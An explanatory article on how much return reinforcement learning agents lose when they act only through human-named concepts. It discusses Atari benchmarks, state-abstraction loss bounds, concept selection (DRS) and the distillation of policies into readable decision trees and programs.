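# The performance cost of concept bottleneck policies in reinforcement learning

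## What a concept bottleneck policy is and how its cost is measured

A concept bottleneck policy is a reinforcement learning agent that chooses its actions using only quantities and properties that people have named, such as the position of a ball or whether a door is open. Reinforcement learning programs learn by trial and error from rewards, and most now use a neural network that maps raw images straight to actions. Such a network can play well even when nobody can explain its individual moves. Researchers add the bottleneck so that a person can see the values behind a decision and correct them. The restriction may reduce performance because the agent can't use unnamed information when it chooses an action.

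The performance cost of a concept bottleneck policy is the return of a pixel-based agent minus the return of the concept bottleneck policy on the same task, under stated training conditions. A negative cost means that the bottleneck policy did better. For example, in the Atari game Pong, where two paddles return a ball until one side has 21 points, a standard pixel-based agent receives the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels, or 28,224 numbers in total. The concept version in *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) uses seven numbers: two coordinates for the ball (one of them relative to the paddle), two for the ball's velocity, and the paddle's velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The cost is how many points lower the second agent's return is.

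### Agents, rewards and return

At each step the agent receives a state, picks an action, and gets back a reward and a new state. In Pong, the state is usually several recent frames, because a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. The actions are up, down and stay, and the reward is +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions.

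The return is the total reward over an episode, which for an Atari game is normally one playthrough. During training, most agents maximise a discounted return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a Pong point won sixty steps from now counts for about 0.55 of a point won immediately. Researchers nevertheless report the undiscounted game score. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that agents generally score better when they train on the discounted return, even though the test score is undiscounted. They also warn that a high score does not always mean good play, because in some games an agent can collect small rewards in an endless loop without ever attempting what a human would consider the goal.

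Most of the studies compared here train their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO collects experience with the current policy, estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and then updates the policy several times to favour the better ones. To keep one batch of experience from ruining the policy, it removes the incentive to move any action's probability outside a narrow range around its old value, for example 0.8 to 1.2 times that value.

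### The bottleneck as a composition

A concept bottleneck splits the policy into two functions:

action = f(g(state))

The concept predictor g turns the state into a short list of concept values, and the action selector f turns that list into an action. The bottleneck is hard if f receives only this list, and soft if f also receives information through a channel whose values are not named concepts.

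Concept bottleneck policies take their form from image classification. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) graded knee arthritis from x-rays by first predicting ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and identified 200 bird species by first predicting 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Earlier versions of the idea existed, but end-to-end networks had overtaken them in accuracy, and interpretable models had gained a reputation for performing worse. Koh and colleagues found that, even in image classification, the effect on accuracy depended on the task and the training scheme. On the x-rays, their best bottleneck models had a slightly lower root mean square error than the unrestricted network (0.418 against 0.441). On the birds, the unrestricted network misclassified 17.5% of photographs. Bottleneck models misclassified about 24%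 when the concept predictor was trained without regard to the species labels, and 19.9% when it was trained together with the species classifier, which lets the network adjust its concepts slightly to suit the task.

The split also lets a person overwrite a wrong concept value and have f recompute its answer, which is called test-time intervention. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies both the composition and the intervention to agents, and proposes viewing a set of concepts as a way of grouping states. f cannot distinguish two states with the same concept values. If they call for different actions, f has to choose one for both, which can lower return.

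A concept used to classify bird photographs, such as wing colour, describes one object in one picture, but games also require relational concepts, which are computed from two or more objects or from one object over time. In Pong, the agent needs the difference between the ball's height and the paddle's, and the direction in which the ball has moved since the last frame, to decide which way to move. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore gave their Atari agents, called SCoBots, a second layer of concepts that fixed formulas compute from the objects. These include distances along each axis, speed, velocity, and the point where one object's path will meet another.

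### The test beds

Most of these comparisons run on the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games. Outside developers made the games for human players, so no researcher could shape them to suit a method. But the console had no source of randomness, so an agent can reach a high score by memorising a sequence of moves. To counter this, Machado and colleagues recommend "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action regardless of what the agent chose.

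Training a concept bottleneck policy on Atari games requires someone to supply the concepts, and these can be read from the console's memory instead of the image. The console keeps its whole game state in 128 bytes. In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) worked out which bytes hold what. They had people, random agents and trained agents play while a simple colour-matching program tracked the objects on the screen. They looked for correlations between object positions and each byte, and altered single bytes to see what moved. Some games needed further decoding, such as Kangaroo, where the memory stores the player's height as a category, not a coordinate. With the colour-matching program as the reference and a tolerance of five pixels, the memory method averaged an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections, with 100 as perfect) of 93.9 on seven games, compared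 with 31.5 and 77.3 for two learned object detectors.

Reading concepts from memory is convenient but biases the comparison with pixel-based agents. A pixel-based agent has to learn to find the ball, while the concept agent is given its coordinates. Memory also includes objects that are missing from the current screen because they are blinking or hidden behind others. The bias can also favor the pixel-based agent, because OCAtari's object lists leave out the background, so a concept agent playing MsPacman can't see the maze. The OCAtari study reports that PPO agents given only object positions did at least as well as pixel-based PPO agents on eight games. This shows that positions are enough for those games, but not how much performance an agent would lose if it had to extract the positions itself.

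Besides Atari, researchers use small control tasks whose concepts come directly from the program's source code. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity describe the full state. In DoorKey, one of the MiniGrid tasks set on a small grid of cells, the agent must fetch a key and open a door to reach a goal. Its twelve concepts include the key's position, whether the door is open and which neighbouring cells are free. These concepts cover nearly everything that matters in each task, so a small performance loss here is weak evidence that the loss would also be small in richer environments.

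### Putting scores on one scale

A difference of ten points means a great deal in Pong and nothing in Kangaroo, where scores run to thousands. Researchers therefore convert each game score to a human-normalised score:

100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Normalised scores set random play to 0 and a reference human to 100. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues report a score of 17.5 for their concept bottleneck policy on Pong, with random play at −20.7 and the human at 14.6. The policy's normalised score is therefore 100 × (17.5 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7), or about 108. Their pixel-based agent scored 16.4, or about 105 when normalised. The performance cost is then −3 normalised points, or −1.1 Pong points, a difference smaller than the reported spread of either agent (1.8 and 1.5). A perfect Pong score of 21 normalises to 118, so there is little room for a cost to appear once both agents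 play this well.

Human-normalised scores can exaggerate differences in games where the human reference is close to random play. In Boxing, the human reference is 4.3 and random play gets 0.1, so the denominator is only 4.2. In the same table, a pixel-based agent scored 90.3 on Boxing and a concept bottleneck policy with human guidance scored 69.0, a gap of about 21 raw points that becomes about 507 normalised points. An average over games that included this figure would mostly reflect Boxing, so it is safer to report the performance cost for each game. (In one of the paper's charts, the human Boxing score is set to 100 to keep the chart legible.)

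Some studies use a different baseline. Ye and colleagues report reward as a percentage of what a PPO agent earns when it is given the true concepts. A score of 100% means that the agent lost no reward by learning the concepts from images. This score does not measure the performance cost of the bottleneck, because it includes no comparison with a pixel-based agent.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

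Machado and colleagues found that Atari researchers often compared results from differing protocols without saying so. For a cost figure, these are the conditions that both agents need to share, or that the study at least has to state:

- The version of the game. The two versions in common use, v4 and v5, differ in whether actions stick (in v5 the emulator repeats the last action a quarter of the time) and in how many frames each action lasts.
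- The amount of training, counted in frames. Better agents survive longer, so equal numbers of episodes give them more experience. The length of the run matters as well: in Schulman and colleagues' own tests on 49 games, PPO beat its rival ACER on average reward over the whole of training (30 games won against 18) and lost to it on the last 100 episodes (19 against 28). A concept agent that learns fast and levels off early would look free of cost in a short run.
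- Reward clipping, the habit of replacing every reward with −1, 0 or 1 during training. It keeps the scale of learning similar across games, and it also hides from the agent that some rewards are worth more than others.
- Random seeds, and the choice of which saved agent to test. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues trained each agent three times and tested the best saved version. That is fair if both sides get the same treatment, but three runs are few: their unguided Kangaroo agent averaged 2,777 with a spread of 1,332.
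- The source of the concepts, whether memory, source code or a predictor trained on images, together with any help a person gave, such as deleting concepts or adding rewards.
- The baseline agent: its network, its tuning, and how it picks actions at test time. In *Prism* (2026), a study of Go-playing agents whose concepts carry numbers in place of human names, one bottleneck appeared to beat its unrestricted counterpart. The likely reason was that the unrestricted agent still made occasional random moves during the test and the bottleneck agent did not.

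The baseline needs the most scrutiny because it can change the sign of the measured cost. Suppose a concept bottleneck policy reaches a human-normalised score of 80 on a game, and a pixel-based agent with default settings reaches 70. The cost is −10, so the bottleneck seems to help. If tuning then raises the pixel-based agent's score to 95, the cost becomes +15, even though the concept bottleneck policy is the same.

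Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues ran their pixel-based PPO agent on both v4 and v5 of the Atari games, but ran their concept bottleneck policy only on v5. On Pong, the pixel-based agent scored 16.4 on v5 and 20.9 on v4, while the concept agent scored 17.5. On Kangaroo, the pixel-based agent scored 790 on v5 and 13,297 on v4, while the concept agent scored 4,050. The like-for-like comparison is on v5, where the concept agent scored higher in both games. But the v4 runs also used clipped rewards and a different frame skip, so the table does not show which of the changes lowered the pixel-based agent's v5 scores, or how much of its deficit better tuning would recover.

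## What theory says about the return a bottleneck can lose

Tuning and training time affect the measured cost, but part of it would remain even if both agents trained perfectly, because concepts hide differences between states. Computer scientists studied this loss in work on state abstraction well before concept bottlenecks existed. A state abstraction sorts a task's states into groups, and the agent must treat all the states in a group alike. A set of concepts is a state abstraction that groups states with the same concept values. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, by Raman, Milani and Fang, uses this connection to work out which concepts an agent needs.

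### How much merging states can cost

Whether it does harm to merge two states depends on their Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the discounted return the agent gets if it takes action a now and plays optimally afterwards. The Q-distance between two states is the largest gap between their Q-values over all actions:

D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The abstraction error ε of a set of concepts is the largest Q-distance between any two states that share the same concept values.

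If ε is 0, merging states loses no return. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) illustrates this with a grid ten cells high and four wide. The agent can move left, right or up, and it earns reward only at the top. Sideways moves never bring it closer to the top, so all four cells in a row have the same Q-values. An agent that knows only its row can do as well as one that knows its exact cell, and has ten states to learn about instead of forty.

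For ε above 0, they proved a limit on the loss. Suppose an agent solves the merged task and applies the solution to the original one. In any state s,

V*(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2ε / (1−γ)²

where V*(s) is the best discounted return available from s, and V_c(s) is the return of the policy that sees only the groups. The proof has three steps:

1. Treating merged states as one puts an error of up to ε into the Q-values at each step. The discounted sum ε + γε + γ²ε + … equals ε/(1−γ), so the Q-values of the merged task are off by at most that much.
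2. The agent picks the action that looks best in the merged task. In the worst case the merged task overrates this action by ε/(1−γ) and underrates the truly best action by the same amount, so the choice costs up to 2ε/(1−γ).
3. The agent may repeat the mistake at every step. Adding up the discounted losses brings in a second factor of 1/(1−γ).

After merging, the current group is often not enough to predict what comes next. In Pong, for example, the ball's position alone doesn't show which way it is moving. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) showed that a solution computed as if the groups were ordinary states still solves the original task, provided that the optimal Q-values are (approximately) the same throughout each group. Hutter groups whole histories, so the result also covers concepts such as speed that depend on earlier frames. Abel and colleagues credit him with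 proving the same bound in a different way.

### A ring of four states

Raman and colleagues illustrate good and bad concepts with four states in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. The agent can move left, move right or stay. Any action gives a reward of 1 in states 1 and 3 and 0 in states 2 and 4. The best policy stays in states 1 and 3 and moves to a neighbour from states 2 and 4. With γ = 0.9, its return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 from states 1 and 3 and 0.9 × 10 = 9 from states 2 and 4, an average of 9.5 over the four starting states.

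| State | Reward per step | Q-value of staying | Q-value of moving (either way) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 8.1 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 8.1 | 9 |

Suppose the agent sees a single yes-or-no concept, whether its state number is even. This merges state 1 with state 3 and state 2 with state 4. Each pair has identical rows in the table, so ε is 0 and the agent can still average 9.5.

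Now suppose that the only concept is whether the state number is divisible by 3. States 1, 2 and 4 then look the same, so the agent must take the same action in all of them. If it stays, it earns nothing from states 2 and 4, so it does better to keep moving in one direction, say right, until it reaches state 3. From state 2 it still gets 9. From state 1 it collects 1, passes through state 2, and gets 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 instead of 10. From state 4 it passes through states 1 and 2, and gets 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.19 instead of 9. The average over all four starting states is 9.07, which Raman and colleagues report as 9.1.

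The largest actual loss at any state is 0.9, at state 1. States 1 and 2 differ most in the value of staying, 10 against 8.1, so ε = 1.9 and the bound on the loss is 2 × 1.9 / 0.1² = 380. This bound is uninformative because no policy in this task can get a return above 10. Abel and colleagues note that their bound means nothing once it reaches 1/(1−γ), the highest value possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound is therefore informative only when ε is below (1−γ)/2, which is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at the more common γ = 0.99.

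The bound is loose at each of the three steps of the proof, which in the ring allow errors of 19, 38 and 380. If the merged task weights states 1, 2 and 4 equally, the value of staying is 7.83 in the merged task and 10 in the real state 1, so the error is about 2.2 instead of 19. The agent's wrong choice in state 1 reduces the return by 0.9 instead of 38. The third step allows a loss of 380, but the agent makes that mistake only once, because it then reaches state 3 and stays there.

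The bound's looseness matters more because ε doesn't always rank concepts correctly. Replacing "divisible by 3" with "state number above 2" merges state 1 with 2 and state 3 with 4. ε is still 1.9 and the bound is still 380, but the agent can no longer stay in state 1 without also staying in state 2, where it earns nothing. With one fixed action per group, the best average it can reach is 7.03, and its loss from the worst starting state is 9 instead of 0.9. Letting it randomise narrows this gap but can't close it. ε depends only on the worst pair of merged states, not on whether the agent can recover from a mistake.

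In a closely related setting, a better proof could not remove the squared factor. Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, studied agents that store one value per group of states. He proved that, for any γ, the loss on some task comes arbitrarily close to a bound with the same (1−γ)² in the denominator. In his example, states that the agent hardly ever visits make one group look bad, and the agent takes a penalty at every step to stay out of it. Weighting states by how often the agent visits them removes one of the two factors, although Van Roy knew of no algorithm guaranteed to find such a solution in general.

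Experiments also suggest that return can drop suddenly as ε grows. In Taxi, a grid task where the agent picks up passengers and drops them at their destinations, Abel and colleagues found that return held steady up to an ε of about 0.02, where the bound, with their γ of 0.95, already allowed a loss of 16 out of a possible 20. Return fell steeply at larger ε, because the agent earns no reward once the merging hides something it needs to reach the goal. In a task with random transitions and many near-optimal policies, return declined smoothly. DoorKey is probably closer to Taxi, since an agent that can't tell whether the door is open may never reach the goal.

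### Why a hard bottleneck can't raise the best possible return

A hard concept bottleneck policy f(g(state)) maps states to actions, so it is also available to an unrestricted agent. The best bottleneck policy therefore can't earn a higher return than the best unrestricted policy. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) makes the corresponding point about fixed groupings of states in general: keeping every state separate gives optimal performance, and coarser groupings give up some return in exchange for a smaller problem.

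When a concept bottleneck policy outscores a pixel-based agent, as happened on Pong and Kangaroo in the v5 tests of Delfosse and colleagues, the pixel-based agent must have scored below the best return its input allowed. The natural explanation is that the concept agent had an easier learning problem.

This argument holds only if the concept predictor works from the same input as the pixel-based agent. Concepts read from the Atari console's memory can include objects not currently on screen, so an agent that gets them could have a higher maximum return. A flawed test can also produce an apparent gain, as probably happened in *Prism*, where the baseline made random moves at test time.

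### Four parts of the measured cost

The performance cost compares two trained agents. It therefore mixes losses that the bottleneck makes unavoidable with differences in how well each agent happened to train. Four differences in return add up to it exactly:

- **Missing concepts.** The best return possible from the full input, minus the best return possible from the true values of the chosen concepts.
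- **Wrong concept values.** The further drop in the best possible return when the action selector receives a predictor's output instead of the true values.
- **A restricted action selector.** The further drop when the action selector has to take a readable form, such as a small decision tree.
- **Learning.** The concept agent's shortfall from its own best possible return, minus the pixel-based agent's shortfall from its best. This part is negative when concepts make learning easier.

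Suppose the best possible score in a game is 100. The chosen concepts lower the maximum to 90, prediction errors lower it to 85, and using a decision tree lowers it to 80. After training, the concept agent scores 78, 2 points below its maximum, and the pixel-based agent scores 70, 30 points below its own. The return lost to the bottleneck is then 10 + 5 + 5 + (2 − 30) = −8. The bottleneck appears to help, although it lowers the best achievable score by 20 points.

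The parts of the lost return due to missing concepts and to the restricted selector can't be negative. Wrong concept values normally lower return too, but they can occasionally raise it, because a predictor's errors may carry information about the state that the true concept values leave out.

Theory supports the idea that coarser states speed up learning. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015) studies how an agent with limited data should choose among several state groupings supplied by an expert. Its bound on the loss is 2/(1−γ)² times the sum of two errors. The approximation error comes from the grouping, and no amount of data reduces it. The estimation error comes from having too few observations. It shrinks with the square root of the number of observations for the least-tried combination of group and action, so four times as much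 data halves it. A coarse grouping can therefore give the smaller total when data is scarce, but finer groupings do better when data is plentiful.

Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States*, reached a similar conclusion for an agent that learns as it plays. Their groups contain pairs of a state and an action, not states alone. Over K episodes of H steps each, with M such groups, the total return the agent loses compared with optimal play grows no faster than

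√(H⁵MK) + εHK

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The first term depends on the number of groups and not on the number of raw states, and its share per episode fades as K grows. The second term doesn't fade: the agent may go on losing an amount on the order of ε at every step. That is a much better guarantee than the 2ε/(1−γ)² bound, although an ε as large as the ring's 1.9 would still permit losing all the reward, which can't exceed 1 per step. Dong and colleagues analysed an algorithm that stores a single value estimate for each group. Atari agents use neural networks, so the result supports the direction of the trade but can't predict its size in a game such as Pong.

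### Choosing which concepts to keep

Adding concepts reduces the first part of the loss in return, but a policy that uses hundreds of them is hard for a person to follow. Raman and colleagues therefore ask which k of K candidate concepts lose the least return. Each concept is a yes-or-no statement that compares a quantity to a threshold, such as "paddle height above 0".

Choosing the k concepts that give the highest return is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless the widely believed conjecture P ≠ NP is false. The proof starts from weighted maximum coverage, a known NP-hard problem in which each set contains some weighted items and the task is to pick k sets that cover the greatest total weight. Each item becomes a pair of states, one where only "left" earns the item's weight and another where only "right" does. Each set becomes a concept that tells apart the two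 states of every item in the set. If the chosen concepts separate a pair, the agent earns the item's full weight. Otherwise it has to guess and earns half on average. Finding the best k concepts is then the same as finding the best k sets. The problem is still NP-hard when the concept values are perfect and the optimal Q-values are known.

Their algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), works as follows:

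1. Train an ordinary policy without a bottleneck, and a separate network that estimates Q-values.
2. Let the policy play for 200,000 steps, and record the distinct combinations of concept values that occur. In Pong, with 228 candidate concepts, only 1,951 combinations came up.
3. Compute the Q-distance for each pair of recorded states.
4. Have an optimisation program choose at most k concepts so that the summed Q-distance of the pairs left merged is as small as possible. The choice must also separate a minimum share, normally 75%, of the pairs in which the ordinary policy takes different actions.

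Once the ordinary policy and the Q-values were available, choosing the concepts took under ten minutes per environment, whereas training a policy can take hours. Because DRS starts from an ordinary policy, it is a way to convert an existing one. It still worked in MiniGrid when that policy had trained for only 100,000 steps. Raman and colleagues also proved that if the estimated Q-values are off by at most δ, the ε of the chosen concepts is at most 4δ above the best achievable.

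DRS provably finds the set of k concepts with the smallest possible ε if it has no minimum share and separates pairs strictly in order of their Q-distance. The experiments used the minimum share and dropped the strict ordering, which had lowered performance in CartPole, so the proof doesn't cover the algorithm that produced the results. The sum of the merged pairs' Q-distances also doesn't always distinguish better concepts from worse ones. In the ring, this sum is 3.8 for both "divisible by 3" and "state number above 2", even though one allows an average return of 9.07 and the other only about 7.

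Raman and colleagues proved that even with near-perfect concept predictors, ε can reach its maximum if an adversary chooses where the errors fall. The adversary picks the two states with the largest Q-distance and, in one of them, flips every concept that tells them apart. The two states then look identical, although no concept is wrong in more than one state. The result concerns ε, so the agent could still lose little return if it rarely visits the state with the wrong concepts.

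Real prediction errors are not chosen by an adversary, so a second version, DRS-log, assumes they are random and independent. If two states differ in a concept and the predictor is right with probability p, its predictions for them still differ with probability p² + (1−p)², because it must be right about both or wrong about both. That is 90.5% for a predictor that is 95% accurate and 74.5% for one that is 85% accurate. DRS-log therefore favors sets in which several concepts separate the important pairs. If two concepts separate a pair and each is predicted with 85% accuracy, at least one prediction differs about 93.5% of the time. The independence assumption is strong, since a frame that is hard to read is likely to cause errors in several concepts at once.

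### The selection experiments

Raman and colleagues tested DRS with six random seeds on CartPole, a MiniGrid task with a key and a door, Pong, Boxing and a simulator of type 1 diabetes in which the agent picks an insulin dose every five simulated minutes. They compared it with picking concepts at random, by how evenly a concept splits into yes and no (variance), and by how much it reduces the spread of Q-values (greedy). Each method kept a quarter of the candidates, or three of twelve in CartPole.

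With true concept values, DRS earned the highest reward in four of the five environments, beating the best alternative by 159% in CartPole, 44% in glucose control, 28% in MiniGrid and 5% in Boxing. It did poorly in Pong. With concepts predicted from images, DRS and DRS-log led or were near-optimal in all four environments tested, and in CartPole both were at least 58% ahead. Glucose control was left out because its predictors made no errors. The image-based predictors gave the action selector raw scores instead of rounded yes-or-no answers, so it also had information about how confident each prediction was. DRS also led when a simulated user corrected some of the concepts during play.

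In MiniGrid, DRS kept 11 of the 44 candidate concepts on average. These included three of the four about the direction the agent faces, which the variance and greedy methods left out, but only one of the ten about the key's position.

CartPole experiments that varied the number of concepts and the accuracy of the predictors separately match the first two parts of the lost return. On a scale where 100 is a perfect 500-step run, the agent scored at most 38 (190 steps) with two concepts and at most 43 with 85% accurate predictors. It reached 77 with three concepts and 95% accuracy. In MiniGrid, extra concepts raised the final score, while extra accuracy mostly shortened training. In glucose control and Pong, the agent needed predictors with more than 95% accuracy to get close to the top score.

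Raman and colleagues rescaled these rewards within each environment, with the lowest possible reward at 0 and the highest at 100. The original range was 0 to 500 in CartPole and −21 to 21 in Pong. For glucose control, they set the range, −20 to 40, from the results of the policies themselves. The scale doesn't include the score of a pixel-based agent, so the results rank sets of concepts against each other but don't measure the performance cost, which is how far each set falls behind such an agent. Where the top of the scale is a true maximum, it limits that gap. In MiniGrid, agents with 95% accurate predictors scored 93, so no agent could beat them by more than 7 points.

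The percentages also depend on where the scale starts. A Pong agent that loses by 10 points scores 26 on this scale and one that loses by 5 scores 38, so the second agent's score is 45% higher, although both lose.

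## The cost of a readable action rule: trees, logic and programs

A concept bottleneck limits what an agent can base its actions on. Many studies add a second limit by requiring the agent to choose actions from the concepts with a decision tree, a list of logical rules or a short program that a person can read. Papers often report the two limits as one, but an agent can have either without the other. The neural version of SCoBots acts on named concepts through a network. The Atari agents in *ReShap* (2026) instead use decision trees that split on 16 unnamed features, which a network computes from the image, so a reader can follow every branch without learning what it tests.

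Comparing a tree over concepts with a pixel-based agent mixes the effect of limiting the input to concepts with the effect of limiting the policy to a tree. A comparison isolates the performance loss from the readable rule only if both agents receive the same concepts and differ only in the action selector.

### Why a network over concepts is hard to read

The SCoBots action selector starts out as a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. With the seven Pong concepts described earlier as inputs and three actions as outputs, a network of this shape has 4,867 parameters. Each unit in the first layer adds up all seven concepts with its own weights and replaces a negative total with zero. The second layer does the same with the 64 results, and each action's score combines all 64 of its outputs. A person can read the ball's height from the concepts, but no single weight stands for a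 reason such as "the ball is above the paddle".

Networks are also hard for software to analyse. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, asked how far the seven Pong values can shift before the chosen action changes. For a decision tree, computing this took under 2.9 seconds per state. For a network with the same inputs, a specialised checking tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

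In the SCoBots study, Delfosse and colleagues cite a proof that every network of this type is equivalent to some decision tree. The equivalent tree is hard to read, however, because it can be enormous and each test uses a weighted sum of all the inputs. They therefore train the network, then distil it into a smaller tree that approximates it.

### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

SCoBots uses VIPER, the distillation method that Bastani and colleagues introduced. It works as follows:

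1. Train a neural policy, the teacher, and keep its Q-values.
2. Let the teacher play, and record each state with the action it chose.
3. Give each recorded state a weight, V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), where V(s) is the return the teacher expects from that state. The weight is the most that one wrong action there could cost. Draw a training set from the recorded states in proportion to these weights.
4. Fit a decision tree to the training set. The standard algorithm, CART, repeatedly splits the data at the threshold that best separates the actions.
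5. Let the tree play. Its mistakes lead to states that the teacher never reached, so record these as well, with the action the teacher would have taken there.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, and keep the tree that plays best.

Step 5 comes from an older method called DAgger. Without it, the tree would have no examples of how to recover from its own errors. VIPER adds step 3. Suppose the teacher's Q-values range from 4.9 to 5.0 in a frame where the ball is moving away from the paddle, and from 4.0 to 5.0 in a frame where the ball is about to pass it. The second frame has ten times the weight, so it appears about ten times as often in the training set, and the tree uses more of its splits to get that frame right.

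Bastani and colleagues give an example of why it isn't enough to count how often the tree agrees with its teacher. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor, with a large prize through a side exit near the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end. The teacher walks left and takes the exit. The readable policy is so simple that it can only go left everywhere or right everywhere. Going left agrees with the teacher in every state but one, but it misses the exit and earns nothing, while going right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly as much as the teacher.

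They also prove that the return lost in distillation equals the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the steps the tree plays, where a is the action the tree takes. This sum ranks the two corridor policies correctly. VIPER's weights are a cruder measure because they assume the worst action instead of the one the tree would take. In the corridor, an invalid move ends the episode from any state, so nearly all states get the same weight and the weighting would not help. The guarantee Bastani and colleagues prove for their general method doesn't extend to decision trees.

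In Pong, VIPER produced much smaller trees than DAgger. To score 20 points, VIPER needed 127 nodes (tests and final actions together), while DAgger needed 3,459. For a perfect 21, VIPER needed 769 nodes, about six times as many as for 20, and DAgger needed 7,967. VIPER's 769-node tree read seven values for the ball and paddle and matched the score of its teacher, a pixel-based agent.

However, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues later found, in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), that trees of a given size scored about the same on Atari Pong with and without VIPER's weights. One explanation they give is that the weights depend on good Q-values, which a PPO teacher doesn't have. With such a teacher, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead, which measures how sure the teacher is, not how much the choice of action affects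 the return. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) agrees that VIPER's trees are smaller than DAgger's, but finds that they are not the best possible for their size.

### Why trees need relational concepts and networks don't

Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots on nine Atari games with and without relational concepts. The agents without them still received object properties such as current and previous positions. Removing the relations noticeably harmed the neural agents only on Seaquest, but it harmed the trees on six of the nine.

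Removing a distance from the concepts loses no information, because the agent can compute it from the two positions. The best return achievable from the concepts therefore stays the same, and the loss comes from the form of the action selector or from learning. A network can compute the distance in a single hidden unit, with a weight of +1 on the ball's height and −1 on the paddle's. An ordinary decision tree compares one concept at a time with a fixed threshold, so it can only approximate the distance in steps.

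Suppose the ball and the paddle can each be at four heights, and the paddle should move up whenever the ball is higher:

| | Paddle at 1 | Paddle at 2 | Paddle at 3 | Paddle at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ball at 4** | up | up | up | – |
| **Ball at 3** | up | up | – | – |
| **Ball at 2** | up | – | – | – |
| **Ball at 1** | – | – | – | – |

With the concept "ball height minus paddle height", the tree needs one test and two leaves (the end points that hold an action). Without the concept, each leaf covers a rectangle of the table. Any rectangle that includes two of the four cells where the heights are equal also includes an "up" cell, so those four cells need four separate leaves. By the same argument, the three "up" cells next to them need three more. The smallest exact tree therefore has seven leaves and six tests, and with n heights it has 2n − 1 leaves.

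The paddle in Atari Pong moves between heights 34 and 190. If the ball covers the same range, a decision tree needs 313 leaves to compare the two heights exactly. The paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an agent could perhaps manage with ten bands of 16 pixels, which take 19 leaves. These counts cover only the height comparison, and the agent also has to consider where the ball is heading.

Kohler and colleagues found the same weakness on eight Atari games. None of their trees with single-concept tests came close to the return of the networks they imitated, even with many nodes. Their method, INTERPRETER, therefore also lets a tree test the difference between any two concepts. These extra tests enlarge the training data. By the study's formula, a game with p concept values needs p(p + 1) columns, or 29,756 for the 172 values in Seaquest. In the games with the most objects, the program ran out of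 memory until the researchers removed values that never change, which cut Seaquest's 172 values to 54.

### Programs, logic rules and equations

INTERPRETER distils a neural policy into a tree and prints the tree as a Python program of nested if-statements. For Atari, the concepts are object positions read from the console's memory, and the baseline is the teacher, the PPO network that the program imitates. Programs with 16 nodes beat their teachers on Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. Kohler and colleagues report that programs with 64 nodes matched or beat their teachers on six of eight games and had comparable scores on the other two. However, they also say that no program matched the teacher on Tennis, even with 64 nodes.

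The printed Pong program has six if-statements and scores 15.5. The pixel-based PPO agent in the SCoBots study scored 16.4 on the same version of the game, so using the readable program would lower the score by about one point, though the two scores come from separate training runs.

NUDGE, introduced in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023), expresses the policy as weighted logical rules. It starts from simple rules, adds conditions one at a time, and keeps the rules whose actions best match those of a trained network. It then learns the weights from reward. One rule for GetOut, a platform game, is to jump when an enemy is close.

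The NUDGE study compared these rules with a neural PPO agent on three games its researchers had built to require reasoning about objects. Both agents received the same object descriptions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the rule. NUDGE scored higher on 3Fishes, where the agent eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones. Its results varied less on GetOut, and it learned faster on Loot, where the agent collects keys to open chests. On a harder version of Loot, NUDGE scored 9.2 and the network 8.4, a gap much smaller than either agent's spread (2.0 and 3.2). NUDGE has an advantage in these games because its vocabulary fits what each game requires, with conditions such as "has key" and "on the right of".

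On Atari, the NUDGE agents used rules supplied by an expert and objects read from the console's memory. They scored 6,259 on Asterix and 21.4 on Freeway. Delfosse and colleagues call this better than a published pixel-based agent on Asterix and similar on Freeway. But the pixel-based PPO agent in the SCoBots study scored 33.6 on Freeway, where the human reference is 29.6. On Asterix, that agent scored 2,127 on v5 of the game and 10,433 on v4, so whether NUDGE scores higher depends on the baseline.

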